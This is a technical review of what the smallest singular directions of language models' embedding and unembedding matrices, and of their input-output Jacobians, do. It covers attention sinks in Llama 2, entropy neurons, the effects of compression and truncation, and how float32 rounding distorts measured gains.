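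These experiments did not include embedding matrices, which the BERT removal test explicitly leaves out. But an argument from the same work applies strongly to W_E, which is far more elongated than any matrix studied there. Unlike a square matrix, an elongated one starts training with all its singular values well above zero, so training can make a direction small relative to the others.

The analogy is limited because the model only looks up rows of W_E, so W_E has no input to suppress. Other layers suppress part of their input when they have a small singular value for a direction along which the input varies strongly, and W_U can do this to the final vector.

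Some of an untied W_E may well be noise left over from initialization, since the input rows of the untied OLMo-1B were still fairly close to their starting directions after 20,000 steps. To test a trailing direction, one could project the initial and trained tables onto it and correlate the tokens' coordinates before and after training. A correlation near 1 would mean that training had barely changed the tokens' relative coordinates along that direction.

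### Position information in GPT-2

GPT-2 small is the clearest example of an input embedding matrix that leaves some directions free for another use, in this case encoding position. At each position, the model adds together two learned vectors, the token's embedding and a position embedding from a separate table with 1,024 rows. If both kinds of vector used the same directions, "dog" at position 40 could produce nearly the same sum as "ran" at position 10.

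Token and position embeddings mostly use different directions. About 30 singular directions capture most of the position table, and these overlap mainly with the trailing directions of W_E. They are also concentrated in around 40 of the model's 768 coordinates, where token embeddings vary much less than usual. As a result, the two kinds of embedding are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.15.

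The position directions also overlap slightly with the first few singular directions of W_E. The average token embedding is large in many of the position coordinates, which may explain this overlap. The uncentred SVD would assign this average to the first singular direction and the small remaining differences between tokens to the last ones, so the same coordinates could contribute to both ends of the spectrum.

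The first layer's weights fit this division. Its attention matrices, which compare tokens at different positions, align with the strongest position directions. Its feed-forward block is mostly insensitive to those directions and responds to the leading token directions, so it processes a token similarly wherever it appears. These comparisons use only the weights, so they show where position information lies but not how much worse GPT-2 would perform without it.

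Llama 2 doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings. It uses rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention calculation, so the need to keep embeddings separate from position vectors can't explain the tail of its W_E.

### The last dozen directions of GPT-2 small

The last few singular directions of GPT-2's unembedding matrix, W_U, seem to help control the model's confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) decomposed W_U with the normalization weights folded in and found that the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. A small group of neurons in the last feed-forward block writes almost entirely to the directions after this drop. These neurons have unusually large output weights, even though weight decay penalises large weights and their output has little direct effect on the logits through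 W_U.

They can still affect the output through LayerNorm. Let r be the part of the final vector that W_U reads and n the perpendicular part that it ignores. Leaving aside LayerNorm's added constant, the logits are proportional to

W_U r / √(|r|² + |n|²)

Increasing n from zero to 1.73 times the length of r doubles the denominator, which halves every logit. Suppose there are only two tokens and their logits differ by 4, giving them probabilities of 98% and 2%. Halving the difference changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. The ranking stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. Stolfo and colleagues call neurons that work this way "entropy neurons", since entropy measures how widely the probability is spread.

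To check this mechanism, they fixed each neuron's activity at its average and measured the change in loss, first with LayerNorm's scale free to change and then with it held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

The mechanism's strength varies between models. The normalization scale accounts for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Disabling the strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B made the model more confident, which lowered the loss when its prediction was right and raised it when the prediction was wrong. The neuron therefore seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

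Carlini and colleagues found the same dozen directions while testing a method for recovering a model's width. The method counts the singular values before the largest proportional drop. It was off by at most one for five of the six open models they tested, but for GPT-2 small it gave 757 instead of 768. At higher numerical precision, all 768 directions were present, but the last dozen or so had much smaller singular values than the rest.

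LayerNorm's subtraction can account for only one of these directions. Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, may explain some of the others. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The singular values of W_U were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was largest for the last ten or so. The researchers suggest that dropout encourages redundant storage, which makes some directions unnecessary. This effect might depend on the model, since the width method gave 1,599 for GPT-2 XL, one less than its true width of 1,600.

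GPT-2 small ties its embeddings, but these results don't show that its raw W_E is equally small along the same dozen directions. The folded matrix and the logits both include the final normalization weights, so a dozen coordinates with weights near zero could produce the same drop, as a few do in Qwen3-1.7B. The results also don't show how much these directions overlap with the roughly 30 that carry position.

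### Dark subspaces and attention sinks in Llama 2

Cancedda studied the tail in more detail in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. By analogy with dark matter, he called the last 5% of the right singular vectors of W_U "U-dark" and the last 5% of those of W_E "E-dark". Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions, so each dark subspace has 256. He initially expected the model to use these subspaces for long-range information that shouldn't interfere with predicting the next token.

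Comparing the weights with the singular vectors showed that some attention heads and feed-forward blocks can write mainly to the dark subspaces. However, training might simply have directed useless output there. To find out, Cancedda built filters that keep only some of his twenty bands. A filter replaces a vector x with

the sum, over all directions i in the kept bands, of (x · v_i) v_i

The simplest filters use the singular vectors of either W_U or W_E and keep the first band, then the first two, and so on. Another type removes only signals that are dark in both matrices. Cancedda applied the filters either to the output of one feed-forward block at a time or to the whole residual stream after a layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts with 13,268 tokens.

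In the 13B model, filtering the feed-forward blocks of layers 0 and 3 had by far the largest effects. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter included the last 5% of directions, so the dark part of that block's output was essential.

The result for layer 0 is more informative about W_E. When the filter kept only the leading directions of W_E, the loss stayed around 9 until the filter included about 90% of them. The unfiltered loss is 2.47, and guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give 10.4. Most of what this first block contributes therefore lies in the trailing directions, where token embeddings have their smallest components. This fits Elhage and colleagues' suggestion that later layers store their results in space that the embeddings leave free.

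Layer 3 creates an attention sink. An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, and the weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first position, which in Llama 2 always holds a special beginning-of-sequence token. This works well if the information the head copies from there hardly affects the next prediction.

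In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward block of layer 3 adds a very long, almost entirely U-dark vector to the first token's residual stream. The vector stays there through most of the model and attracts the surplus attention. The last few layers erase it and write the first token's prediction in its place.

Two further experiments linked the tail to the sink. In the first, Cancedda replaced the filtered part of each token's stream with the corresponding part from another prompt, at the same position and layer. The first token is the same in every prompt and can't be influenced by later tokens, so the swap changes every stream except that one. With the original filters, the loss had dropped suddenly once the filters included the last 5% of directions. With the swap, this drop disappeared. In the second experiment, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the drop returned.

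Cancedda concludes that the dark subspace mainly serves to support attention sinks. The evidence is strong for the first token. But the swap leaves the other tokens with dark components of a realistic size, so it shows only that the details from a particular text matter little there, not that those components are useless. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* finds that changing the bottom band of W_U after the last layer also strongly affects predictions. Attention sinks can't explain this effect, because no attention head reads the stream at that point.

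If the sink accounts for most of the damage from filtering, keeping the last band should protect the model when other bands are removed. Cancedda tested this by keeping the first fourteen bands of W_U and the last one. Applying this filter after layer 12 removes 25% of the directions but raises the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase still lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%.

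Generated text shows a similar pattern. After layer 3, removing the signals that are dark in both matrices made the 13B model repeat itself, in one case producing only "1969" over and over. The text stayed coherent when filters preserved the last band, even with 10% to 20% of the directions removed. The repetition may occur because attention heads copy too much from the preceding text when they have no sink.

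The link to W_E is less consistent than the link to W_U. In the 7B and 13B models, the sink vector is dark in both matrices. In the 70B model, where layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps, it is dark in W_U but not in W_E. An attention sink can therefore form without the trailing directions of W_E.

Some ordinary tokens also receive a lot of attention. From around layer 13 of the 13B model, the U-dark share of their streams rises well above average, but their cosine similarity with the first token stays close to zero. The experiments don't show whether these tokens are additional sinks that use other dark directions or have another function.

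### Evidence from newer models

Gemma 2 2B shows a similar confidence mechanism. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the model with sparse autoencoders, which represent each of its internal vectors as a combination of a few learned features. Features normally respond to specific content, but some "dense" features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and are hard to interpret.

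The researchers measured how much of each feature's input direction lies in the last 10 singular directions of W_U. A random direction would have about 7% of its length there, and 99.6% of the features near the end of the model had less than 20%. Three quarters of the remaining features were dense, and these made up 40% of all dense features. The tokens these features promote are mostly under-trained fragments, which supports the view that token lists are a poor guide to trailing directions.

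Sun and colleagues found that fixing some of these features at constant values changed the spread of the model's probabilities much more than fixing randomly chosen features did. Holding the RMSNorm scale constant reduced the effect of the strongest pair, as the entropy-neuron mechanism predicts. Gemma ties its embeddings, so these directions also belong to the tail of W_E if the normalization weights were not folded into the matrix before the decomposition.

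Other features in the same subspace had almost no effect on the spread. Sun and colleagues speculated that these features might carry the attention-sink signal, but did not test this. They also found directions that track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, but did not compare these directions with the singular vectors of W_E.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows that sink directions can be among the strongest directions in a model's activations. It measures the largest eigenvalue of the attention outputs' covariance, which is the variance along their strongest direction. Removing the sink directions lowers this eigenvalue towards the Marchenko-Pastur edge in most layers. If sink directions are also trailing directions of W_U, as in Llama 2, the same direction can rank near the bottom of the vocabulary spectrum and near the top of the activations.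 However, the paper estimates its sink directions from the activations and doesn't test whether they are trailing directions of either embedding matrix.

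## Does a small singular value mean that a direction does not matter?

If the goal is to approximate W_E closely, the directions with the smallest singular values are the best ones to delete. Keeping only the k directions with the largest singular values gives a matrix of rank k (one whose rows span k directions). Eckart and Young showed in 1936 that no other matrix of rank k approximates the original with a smaller squared error.

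This kind of truncation also saves memory, because we can store the result as a V by k matrix and a k by d matrix. For GPT-2, keeping half of the 768 directions reduces the table from 38.6 million numbers to 19.6 million.

The error is small only if the deleted singular values are small, and in embedding matrices they often aren't. *GroupReduce* (2018) found that all the eigenvalues of the word embedding matrices in an older language model were quite large, so low-rank approximations were poor even when measured by squared error. Squared error is also a flawed measure because, as *LORD* (2023) points out, it ignores the data that the model processes with the matrix.

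### Small differences can have large effects

In the four-token example, the best rank-one approximation keeps only the horizontal direction, which gives every token the embedding (3, 0). The squared error of this approximation is 10% of the total squared length, but the embeddings no longer distinguish nouns from verbs.

Later layers can also amplify a small difference. Suppose two tokens differ by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and the next layer multiplies the first direction by 0.01 and the second by 100. The differences are then 0.1 and 10. Deleting the second direction instead of the first causes 10,000 times less squared error in the embedding table, but 10,000 times more in the layer's output.

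Counting every token equally can be misleading too. If the 100 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 sit at +1 or −1 along one direction and all the others sit at zero, that direction has a singular value of 10. If the other 49,900 tokens sit at +0.1 or −0.1 along a second direction and the common tokens sit at zero, its singular value is about 22. Truncation would delete the first direction before the second, even though the first separates the tokens that make up much of any text.

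Experiments on the matrices inside a model's layers show that the squared error can be misleading. *SVD-LLM* (2024) reports perplexity after plain SVD truncation compressed these matrices by 20%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 18,192, while guessing uniformly among its tokens would give 32,000. Truncation harmed larger models less. In the first generation of LLaMA, perplexity after truncation was 20,061 for the 7B model and 11.3 for the 65B model.

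*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared several compression methods on Pythia-1.4B. One of them reproduced the weights with 37.2% less error than SVD-LLM, which accounts for the inputs a layer receives, but its perplexity was about 3.2 times as high. Its error in the layers' outputs on real text was also about three times as large, so output error was a much better indicator of the increase in perplexity than weight error.

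### Logit distance and prediction change

The output matrix is a good place to study this question because no later layer can compensate for a change to it. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu tested the ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 models mentioned earlier. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens each, using 512 to calculate the average final vector and the other 1,024 to measure effects.

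For each test document, Xu replaced the final vector's component in one of the twenty bands with its average value, which removes whatever distinguished the document in that band. Xu then did the same in eight random subspaces, each with as many directions as the band, and rescaled each change to the same length as the band's change.

To compare the effects, let δ_t be the change in token t's logit minus the average change over all tokens, and let p_t be the token's original probability.

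- The **logit distance** D is the sum of δ_t² over the whole vocabulary.
- The **prediction change** K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed. For small changes, K is approximately F, which is half the variance of the δ_t weighted by the probabilities p_t.

Both D and F can be written as sums over all pairs of tokens s and t:

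D = (1/V) × the sum of (δ_s − δ_t)²

2F = the sum of p_s p_t (δ_s − δ_t)²

D weights every pair of tokens equally, and almost every pair includes a token with a negligible chance of coming next. F gives substantial weight only to pairs of probable tokens.

Xu gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" might each have a probability of 50%. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. With ε = 1, the probability of "cup" rises from 50% to 88%. Making the same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same D, but F is close to zero.

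F/D is the prediction change per unit of logit distance. A step of length ε along the singular direction v_i changes the logit of each token t by ε σ_i u_i(t), so

F/D = ½ ε² σ_i² Var_p(u_i) / (ε² σ_i²) = ½ Var_p(u_i)

where Var_p is the variance weighted by probability. The singular value cancels, and what remains depends on how much the probable tokens differ in their scores on that direction. Xu calculates F/D for each band, divides it by the same ratio for random changes, and calls the resulting list the consequence spectrum.

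### What happens in the bottom band

Over most of the spectrum, the ratio stays within a factor of about two of its value for random changes. It rises steeply over the last few bands and is highest in the bottom band in all ten models. In one set of runs, the ratio in the bottom band was 12 to 38 times its value for random changes.

The ratio could be high even if the total effect were negligible, so comparing changes of equal length is more relevant to whether these directions matter. Changes in the bottom band moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes did, but on average they changed the predictions several times as much. They changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. Cancedda had already found that removing this band after the last layers of Llama 2 did more damage than removing a random subspace of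 the same size.

The effect varied widely between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band changed predictions more than random changes did in 83% to 93% of documents. Its total effect on predictions was larger in only 47% to 68% of documents, because the logits moved much less. The median document had almost no extra loss relative to random changes, and the tenth of documents with the largest extra loss accounted for at least 63% of the total extra loss. These directions therefore matter about as much as random ones for a typical prediction, but far more for some predictions.

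The confidence mechanism described in the previous section can't explain this result, because Xu held the normalization scale fixed. When Xu let the scale adjust in follow-up tests, the band's effect on predictions, relative to that of random changes, grew by at most 21%.

Directions with large singular values matter too. In nine of the ten models, removing what distinguished a document in the top band raised the loss at least as much as doing so in the bottom band. The increases in these models were 0.96 to 1.75 nats for the top band and 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the bottom. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, with increases of 0.60 nats for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom.

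Some earlier results, however, seem to suggest that directions with small singular values matter little. Xu writes that Hu and colleagues reported that the top-ranked tokens mostly kept their ranks after they removed the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, and that Joshi and colleagues found that removing 5% to 15% barely changed task accuracy. When Xu repeated Hu and colleagues' removal on Llama-3.1-8B, the most probable token stayed in first place in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. Xu used different prompts and scoring from Hu and colleagues, which may account for the disagreement.

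### Choosing between the leading candidates

Xu argues that the smallest directions affect predictions so much because the most probable tokens differ along them more than the vocabulary as a whole does. Let w_1 and w_2 be the output rows of the two most probable tokens. The bottom band's share of their difference is the squared length of the part of w_1 − w_2 inside the band, divided by the squared length of w_1 − w_2.

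The bottom band contains 5% of the directions, but its singular values are small, so its expected share for two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary is only about 1.6% to 2%. The share is 7.2 to 10.8 times as high for two tokens picked in proportion to how often the model predicts them, and a further 1.29 to 1.59 times as high for the two leading candidates. Multiplying these ranges puts the candidates' share somewhere between 14% and 35%.

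The effect therefore comes mostly from a general difference between commonly predicted tokens and the rest of the vocabulary, and less from the particular context. This fits the example with 100 common tokens, where the many rare tokens determine which singular values are large.

Between 85% and 99% of the bottom band's extra prediction change involved the two leading candidates. Xu also replaced one document's bottom-band component with that of another document, whose most probable token was the first document's second most probable. In nine of the ten models, this clearly moved the odds towards that token. It closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap between the two documents, beyond what random replacements closed. This was about as much as expected from the band's share of the difference, so the band doesn't seem to have a special role.

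Training may produce this arrangement. In simplified models, training keeps widening the logit gaps between tokens that can follow a context and tokens that can't, while the gaps among the plausible tokens stay finite. Ruling tokens out would then produce large singular values, and choosing among the rest would produce small ones. Xu's data are consistent with the second half of this account but don't establish the first.

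SVD-softmax, an earlier method from 2017, splits the calculation in a similar way. It calculates rough logits from the leading directions to find the most probable words, then calculates exact logits for those words because the rough ones aren't accurate enough.

### Truncating the output matrix

If the directions with the smallest singular values help the model choose between likely tokens, deleting them should be a poor way to compress W_U. Xu tested this by removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the directions without retraining, replacing each removed component with its average. Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random ones, in every model and at every percentage. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats.

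Two other ways of choosing the directions worked better. The first estimates the prediction change that removing each singular direction would cause:

κ_i = the average over documents of ½ × ((h − μ) · v_i)² × σ_i² × Var_p(u_i)

Here h is the normalized final vector and μ is its average. A direction is therefore safe to remove if the final vector hardly varies along it, or if moving along it hardly separates the probable tokens. Removing the 20% of directions with the lowest κ_i raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than removing a random 20% did. At most 27% of these low-κ_i directions were also among those with the smallest singular values.

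The second is whitened truncation, adapted from *SVD-LLM*. It minimizes the average error in the logits on real text, and it can remove any subspace, not just one spanned by singular directions. At 20% removal, it raised the loss less than the κ_i ranking did in nine of the ten models, even though it doesn't account for token probabilities. Between 47% and 63% of the subspace it removed was in the bottom four bands, which contain 20% of the directions. A small singular value is therefore useful evidence that a direction can be removed, but it isn't enough to decide which directions to remove.

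### Why a search engine can remove both ends

EmbedFilter improves a model's performance on some tasks by removing the directions of W_U with the smallest singular values, along with those with the largest. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. Text embeddings represent a whole text as one vector so that a search engine can compare texts by the similarity of their vectors. The paper starts from the observation that a language model's final vectors make poor text embeddings. When the researchers multiplied such vectors by W_U, the highest logits mostly belonged to tokens such as "the" and commas, whatever the text was about.

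To find the directions responsible, they constructed an "average" final vector whose logits approximate the logarithms of the token frequencies:

h = Uᵀ(log f) scaled by 1/σ_i along each v_i

where f is the list of token frequencies. They then removed one singular direction at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The changes were largest at both ends of the spectrum. Small singular values don't produce this pattern automatically, because the factor 1/σ_i in the vector cancels the σ_i in the matrix.

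EmbedFilter keeps only the middle of the spectrum. On 49 datasets from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings, it raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's average score from 46.03 to 52.55 with one prompting method and half of the dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same prompting method, the score rose from 53.52 to 56.61 with only 512 of the 4,096 dimensions. With another prompting method, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of removing half of Qwen's dimensions:

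| What they removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum | 54.57 |
| The smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| The largest singular values | 47.53 |
| The middle of the spectrum | 47.13 |
| Random coordinates | 49.27 |

Removing only the smallest singular values gave most of the improvement, while removing only the largest made the embeddings worse. This is compatible with Xu's findings because the two tasks need different information. A model predicting the next token often has to distinguish between common words such as "the" and "a". For a search engine, that distinction is mostly noise, and a shared component for common words makes unrelated texts look alike.

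The comparison in the table covers one small model. For Mistral, Wu and colleagues also had to shift the range of directions they kept, so the best cutoffs depend on the model.

### Truncating the input matrix

Xu's results also describe W_E in only one of the ten models, Qwen3-1.7B, which uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Even in that model, Xu changed the final vector, not the input embedding. A change to an input embedding passes through every layer, and any layer can amplify or suppress it.

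In GPT-2 small, the first layer seems to matter most, because the later layers depend almost entirely on what it computes from the embeddings. When *Copy Suppression* (2023) subtracted the original token embeddings from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward block, the average loss on 3,000 documents barely changed, from 3.047 to 3.044. A direction with a very small singular value could therefore matter a lot if the first layer amplifies it.

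In *Direction is what you need*, Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2021) truncated the token embedding matrix of BERT-base, an older model that fills in missing words. They compared SVD with a linear autoencoder of the same size, which is a small network trained to reproduce the embeddings while preserving their directions. The table also gives the SVD version's accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

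| Directions kept, of 768 | Perplexity with SVD | Perplexity with the autoencoder | MNLI accuracy with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | 1,130 | 670 | 82.8% |
| About 150 | 5,035 | 1,776 | 81.4% |
| About 75 | 13,501 | 4,478 | 76.6% |

The autoencoder had a larger squared error at every size but a much lower perplexity, so the closest copy of the table was again not the one that worked best in the model. Bałazy and colleagues chose the autoencoder settings that gave the lowest perplexity, which favours it somewhat. BERT also uses this matrix to predict the missing words, so the perplexities may partly reflect errors introduced at the output.

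The MNLI results are better evidence about the input embeddings, because that task doesn't use the output matrix. The original model scored 84.0%, and truncating the embeddings to 300 directions lowered that by only about one percentage point. However, the other layers could have adapted to the new embeddings during fine-tuning.

Models trained from scratch with a low-rank W_E can learn which directions to use, but the low rank still hurts performance. In *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021) proved for a simplified transformer that the rank of the input embedding limits how much widening the network can improve its ability to relate different parts of a text. In their experiments, a model with the low-rank embedding used in ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, did worse than a full-rank model with 75% as many parameters. These results show that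 the number of available directions matters, but not that the directions with the smallest singular values in an ordinary W_E are important.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the matrix's input and output roles. Lu gave GPT-2 separate input and output copies of its shared matrix and compressed one at a time. Compressing the input copy left perplexity almost unchanged (0.17% lower), while similar compression of the output copy raised it by many orders of magnitude. This suggests that GPT-2 tolerates errors in its input embeddings much better than errors in its output matrix.

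This comparison was not one of the study's planned tests, and Lu calls it "a lead, not a result". The method reshapes and compresses each embedding separately, so it doesn't remove the trailing singular directions of the whole table. At the setting that left the input unharmed, the compressed rows took up more space than the originals. Xu, Xu and Mandic (2023) reported in *TensorGPT* that the same kind of compression could shrink GPT-2's embeddings about twofold before performance clearly suffered. That is hard to reconcile with the damage Lu saw on the output side.

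Xu removed the bottom band of W_U and compared the damage with that from removing random subspaces, but no published study seems to have done the same for an untied W_E.

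## What do the singular values of the map from an input embedding to the output show?

The singular values of W_E describe where the tokens' embeddings lie, but the effect on the output of moving an embedding in a given direction also depends on the later layers. The Jacobian J of the map from input embedding to output takes those layers into account. Each singular value σ_i of J is a gain, so a small step of length ε along the right singular vector v_i moves the output by about ε σ_i.

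### Ranking input changes by their effect

Let x be the embedding at one position of a prompt, with all the other embeddings fixed, and let f(x) be the final vector that the model multiplies by W_U. The entry of J in row a and column b is the derivative of output coordinate a with respect to input coordinate b. For a small step of length ε along a unit direction v,

f(x + εv) ≈ f(x) + ε J v

The first right singular vector, v_1, is the input change with the largest effect for its length. The second, v_2, has the largest effect among the changes perpendicular to v_1, and so on. Software computes J by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers.

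A prompt of six tokens has six Jacobians, one for each input embedding. They change with the text because the attention weights and normalization scales depend on the embeddings. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* computed 768 Jacobians in each of four models, using texts that included recipes, poems and Python code. These Jacobians start at the middle layer instead of the input embedding. In all four models, the average Jacobian had different singular values and singular vectors from the individual Jacobians.

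For example, suppose one prompt's Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and another prompt's does the reverse. Each has singular values of 3 and 1, but their average multiplies both coordinates by 2, so its singular values are both 2.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses an averaged Jacobian to translate a model's internal vectors into tokens. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, the average stretches a unit direction v by

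a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average length of the individual responses. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the responses agree across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). If a direction has strong but opposite effects in two contexts, those effects cancel in the average.

The paper also proves that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian don't determine how much the model's internal vectors vary along the Jacobian's directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in those vectors.

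Single layers behave more consistently than the whole model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) found that a layer's Jacobians at different internal vectors are strongly correlated. Part of this correlation may arise because each layer adds its result to its input, which contributes the same identity matrix to every Jacobian. Small differences in each layer's Jacobian can grow when dozens of layers act in sequence, so the whole-model Jacobian can still vary a lot between prompts.

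### Why the last singular value is almost zero

The final normalization removes the length of the vector it receives, so it always makes the model insensitive to one input direction. Let h be the final residual stream vector before normalization. Leaving out a tiny constant in the denominator, RMSNorm returns

y = g ⊙ h × √d / |h|

where g is the list of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Rescaling h leaves y unchanged, so the derivative of y along h is zero, and the Jacobian of the normalization step is

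N = (√d / |h|) × diag(g) × (I − ĥĥᵀ)

Here ĥ is h scaled to length 1, diag(g) has the weights on its diagonal, and the last factor deletes any component along h.

For example, in two dimensions with weights of 1, h = (3, 4) has length 5 and its normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result. The singular values of N are √2/5 ≈ 0.28 for changes perpendicular to (3, 4) and 0 for changes along it.

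The Jacobian of the whole model is J = N B, where B is the Jacobian of everything before the final normalization. If B is invertible, some input change v moves the unnormalized vector along h, and the normalization cancels that movement, so J has at least one zero singular value. If B isn't invertible, J already has one. The lost direction depends on the prompt, since both B and h do.

A model with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, would have two zero singular values, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average coordinate. In practice, the gain along h is small but not zero, because the denominator includes a constant. Llama 3.1 adds 10⁻⁵ to the mean square of h's coordinates, so if that mean square is 1, the normalization step's gain along h is about 10⁻⁵ times its gain in other directions, before multiplication by the weights g.

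If a singular value is zero, changing the input along the corresponding direction has no first-order effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. Adding such a direction to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same first-order effect on the logits. A larger step along that direction can still change the output, because J changes along the way.

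### A spectrum from Llama-3.1-8B

Islam and colleagues report four singular values of J for the prompt "The capital of France is" in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. The last column below gives the output movement predicted from each value for a step of length 0.001.

| Direction | Singular value | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| v_1 | 615.3 | 0.62 |
| v_2 | 386.9 | 0.39 |
| v_50 | 31.1 | 0.03 |
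| v_4096 | About 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |

The last singular value is near zero, as expected from the normalization argument. Islam and colleagues' equation for the model's probabilities multiplies f(x) directly by W_U before the softmax. Llama applies its final RMSNorm immediately before that multiplication, so f(x) must be the normalized vector. The argument would give no reason to expect a zero singular value if f(x) were the output before normalization.

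The exact figure of 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the last singular value of J probably means little. The paper doesn't state the precision used for J, but a float32 decomposition typically has errors of around 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest singular value. Here that is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so in float32 the last value would be indistinguishable from zero.

The paper also describes the singular values as spanning five orders of magnitude in some passages and six in another, but the reported values span eleven (615.3 / (3 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹). Five or six might be the range without the last value, but the paper doesn't report the 4,095th value.

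The spectrum also comes from only one prompt, and the paper barely describes how J was constructed. It doesn't specify which token's embedding was changed. An embedding at the last position reaches the final vector directly through the residual stream, while an earlier one can reach it only through attention, so the two could have quite different spectra.

### When the singular order disappears

To compare the spectrum with the model's actual behaviour, Islam and colleagues added steps of different lengths to the embedding and measured the apparent gain:

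D(ε, v) = |f(x + εv) − f(x)| / ε

In exact arithmetic, D would approach σ_i for very short steps along v_i. D was measured along v_1, v_50, v_500, v_2000 and v_4096, and the changes were followed through the layers.

With a step of 0.1, the responses broadly followed the order of the singular values, but a step that long is too large for the individual values to predict the responses accurately. Along v_1, J gives a predicted movement of 61.5, while the output vector itself would have a length of only √4096 = 64 with normalization weights of 1. A change that large takes the model far outside the region where its response is linear.

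At 10⁻¹⁰, the order disappeared, and the singular directions, single coordinates and a random direction all showed similar growth through the layers, with very large apparent gains near the end.

They also searched for the longest step in each direction that left every bit of the final vector unchanged. This limit was close to 10⁻¹⁰ along all 4,096 directions, with a mean of 8.96 × 10⁻¹¹, a standard deviation of 4.12 × 10⁻¹¹ and occasional values around 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the limit depended on the gain, a step along v_50 could have been about 20 times as long as one along v_1, and a step along v_4096 could have been billions of times as long.

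For mixtures of v_1 and v_2, the limit ranged from 1.80 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.03 × 10⁻¹¹. The largest value is about four times the smallest, as stated in one of the paper's captions, but the text incorrectly describes the variation as four orders of magnitude.

### One coordinate in float32

Rounding can explain both the collapse and the nearly constant limit. A computer can store only certain numbers, so it rounds each result to the nearest one. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) notes that PyTorch, the software most researchers use to run these models, follows the IEEE 754 standard for float32 and float64, and that rounding errors grow with the size of the number.

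If an embedding coordinate is 0.01, the float32 numbers near it are 2⁻³⁰ apart, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A direction of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has typical coordinates of 1/√4096 = 1/64, so a step of 10⁻¹⁰ along it changes the embedding coordinate by about 1.6 × 10⁻¹². That is about one six-hundredth of the spacing, so the sum rounds back to the original number. A step of 0.1 changes the coordinate by about 0.0016, or 1.7 million spacings, so rounding hardly matters.

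The required step length depends on the number format:

| Format | Spacing near 0.01 | Step length needed to change a typical coordinate of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| float64 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

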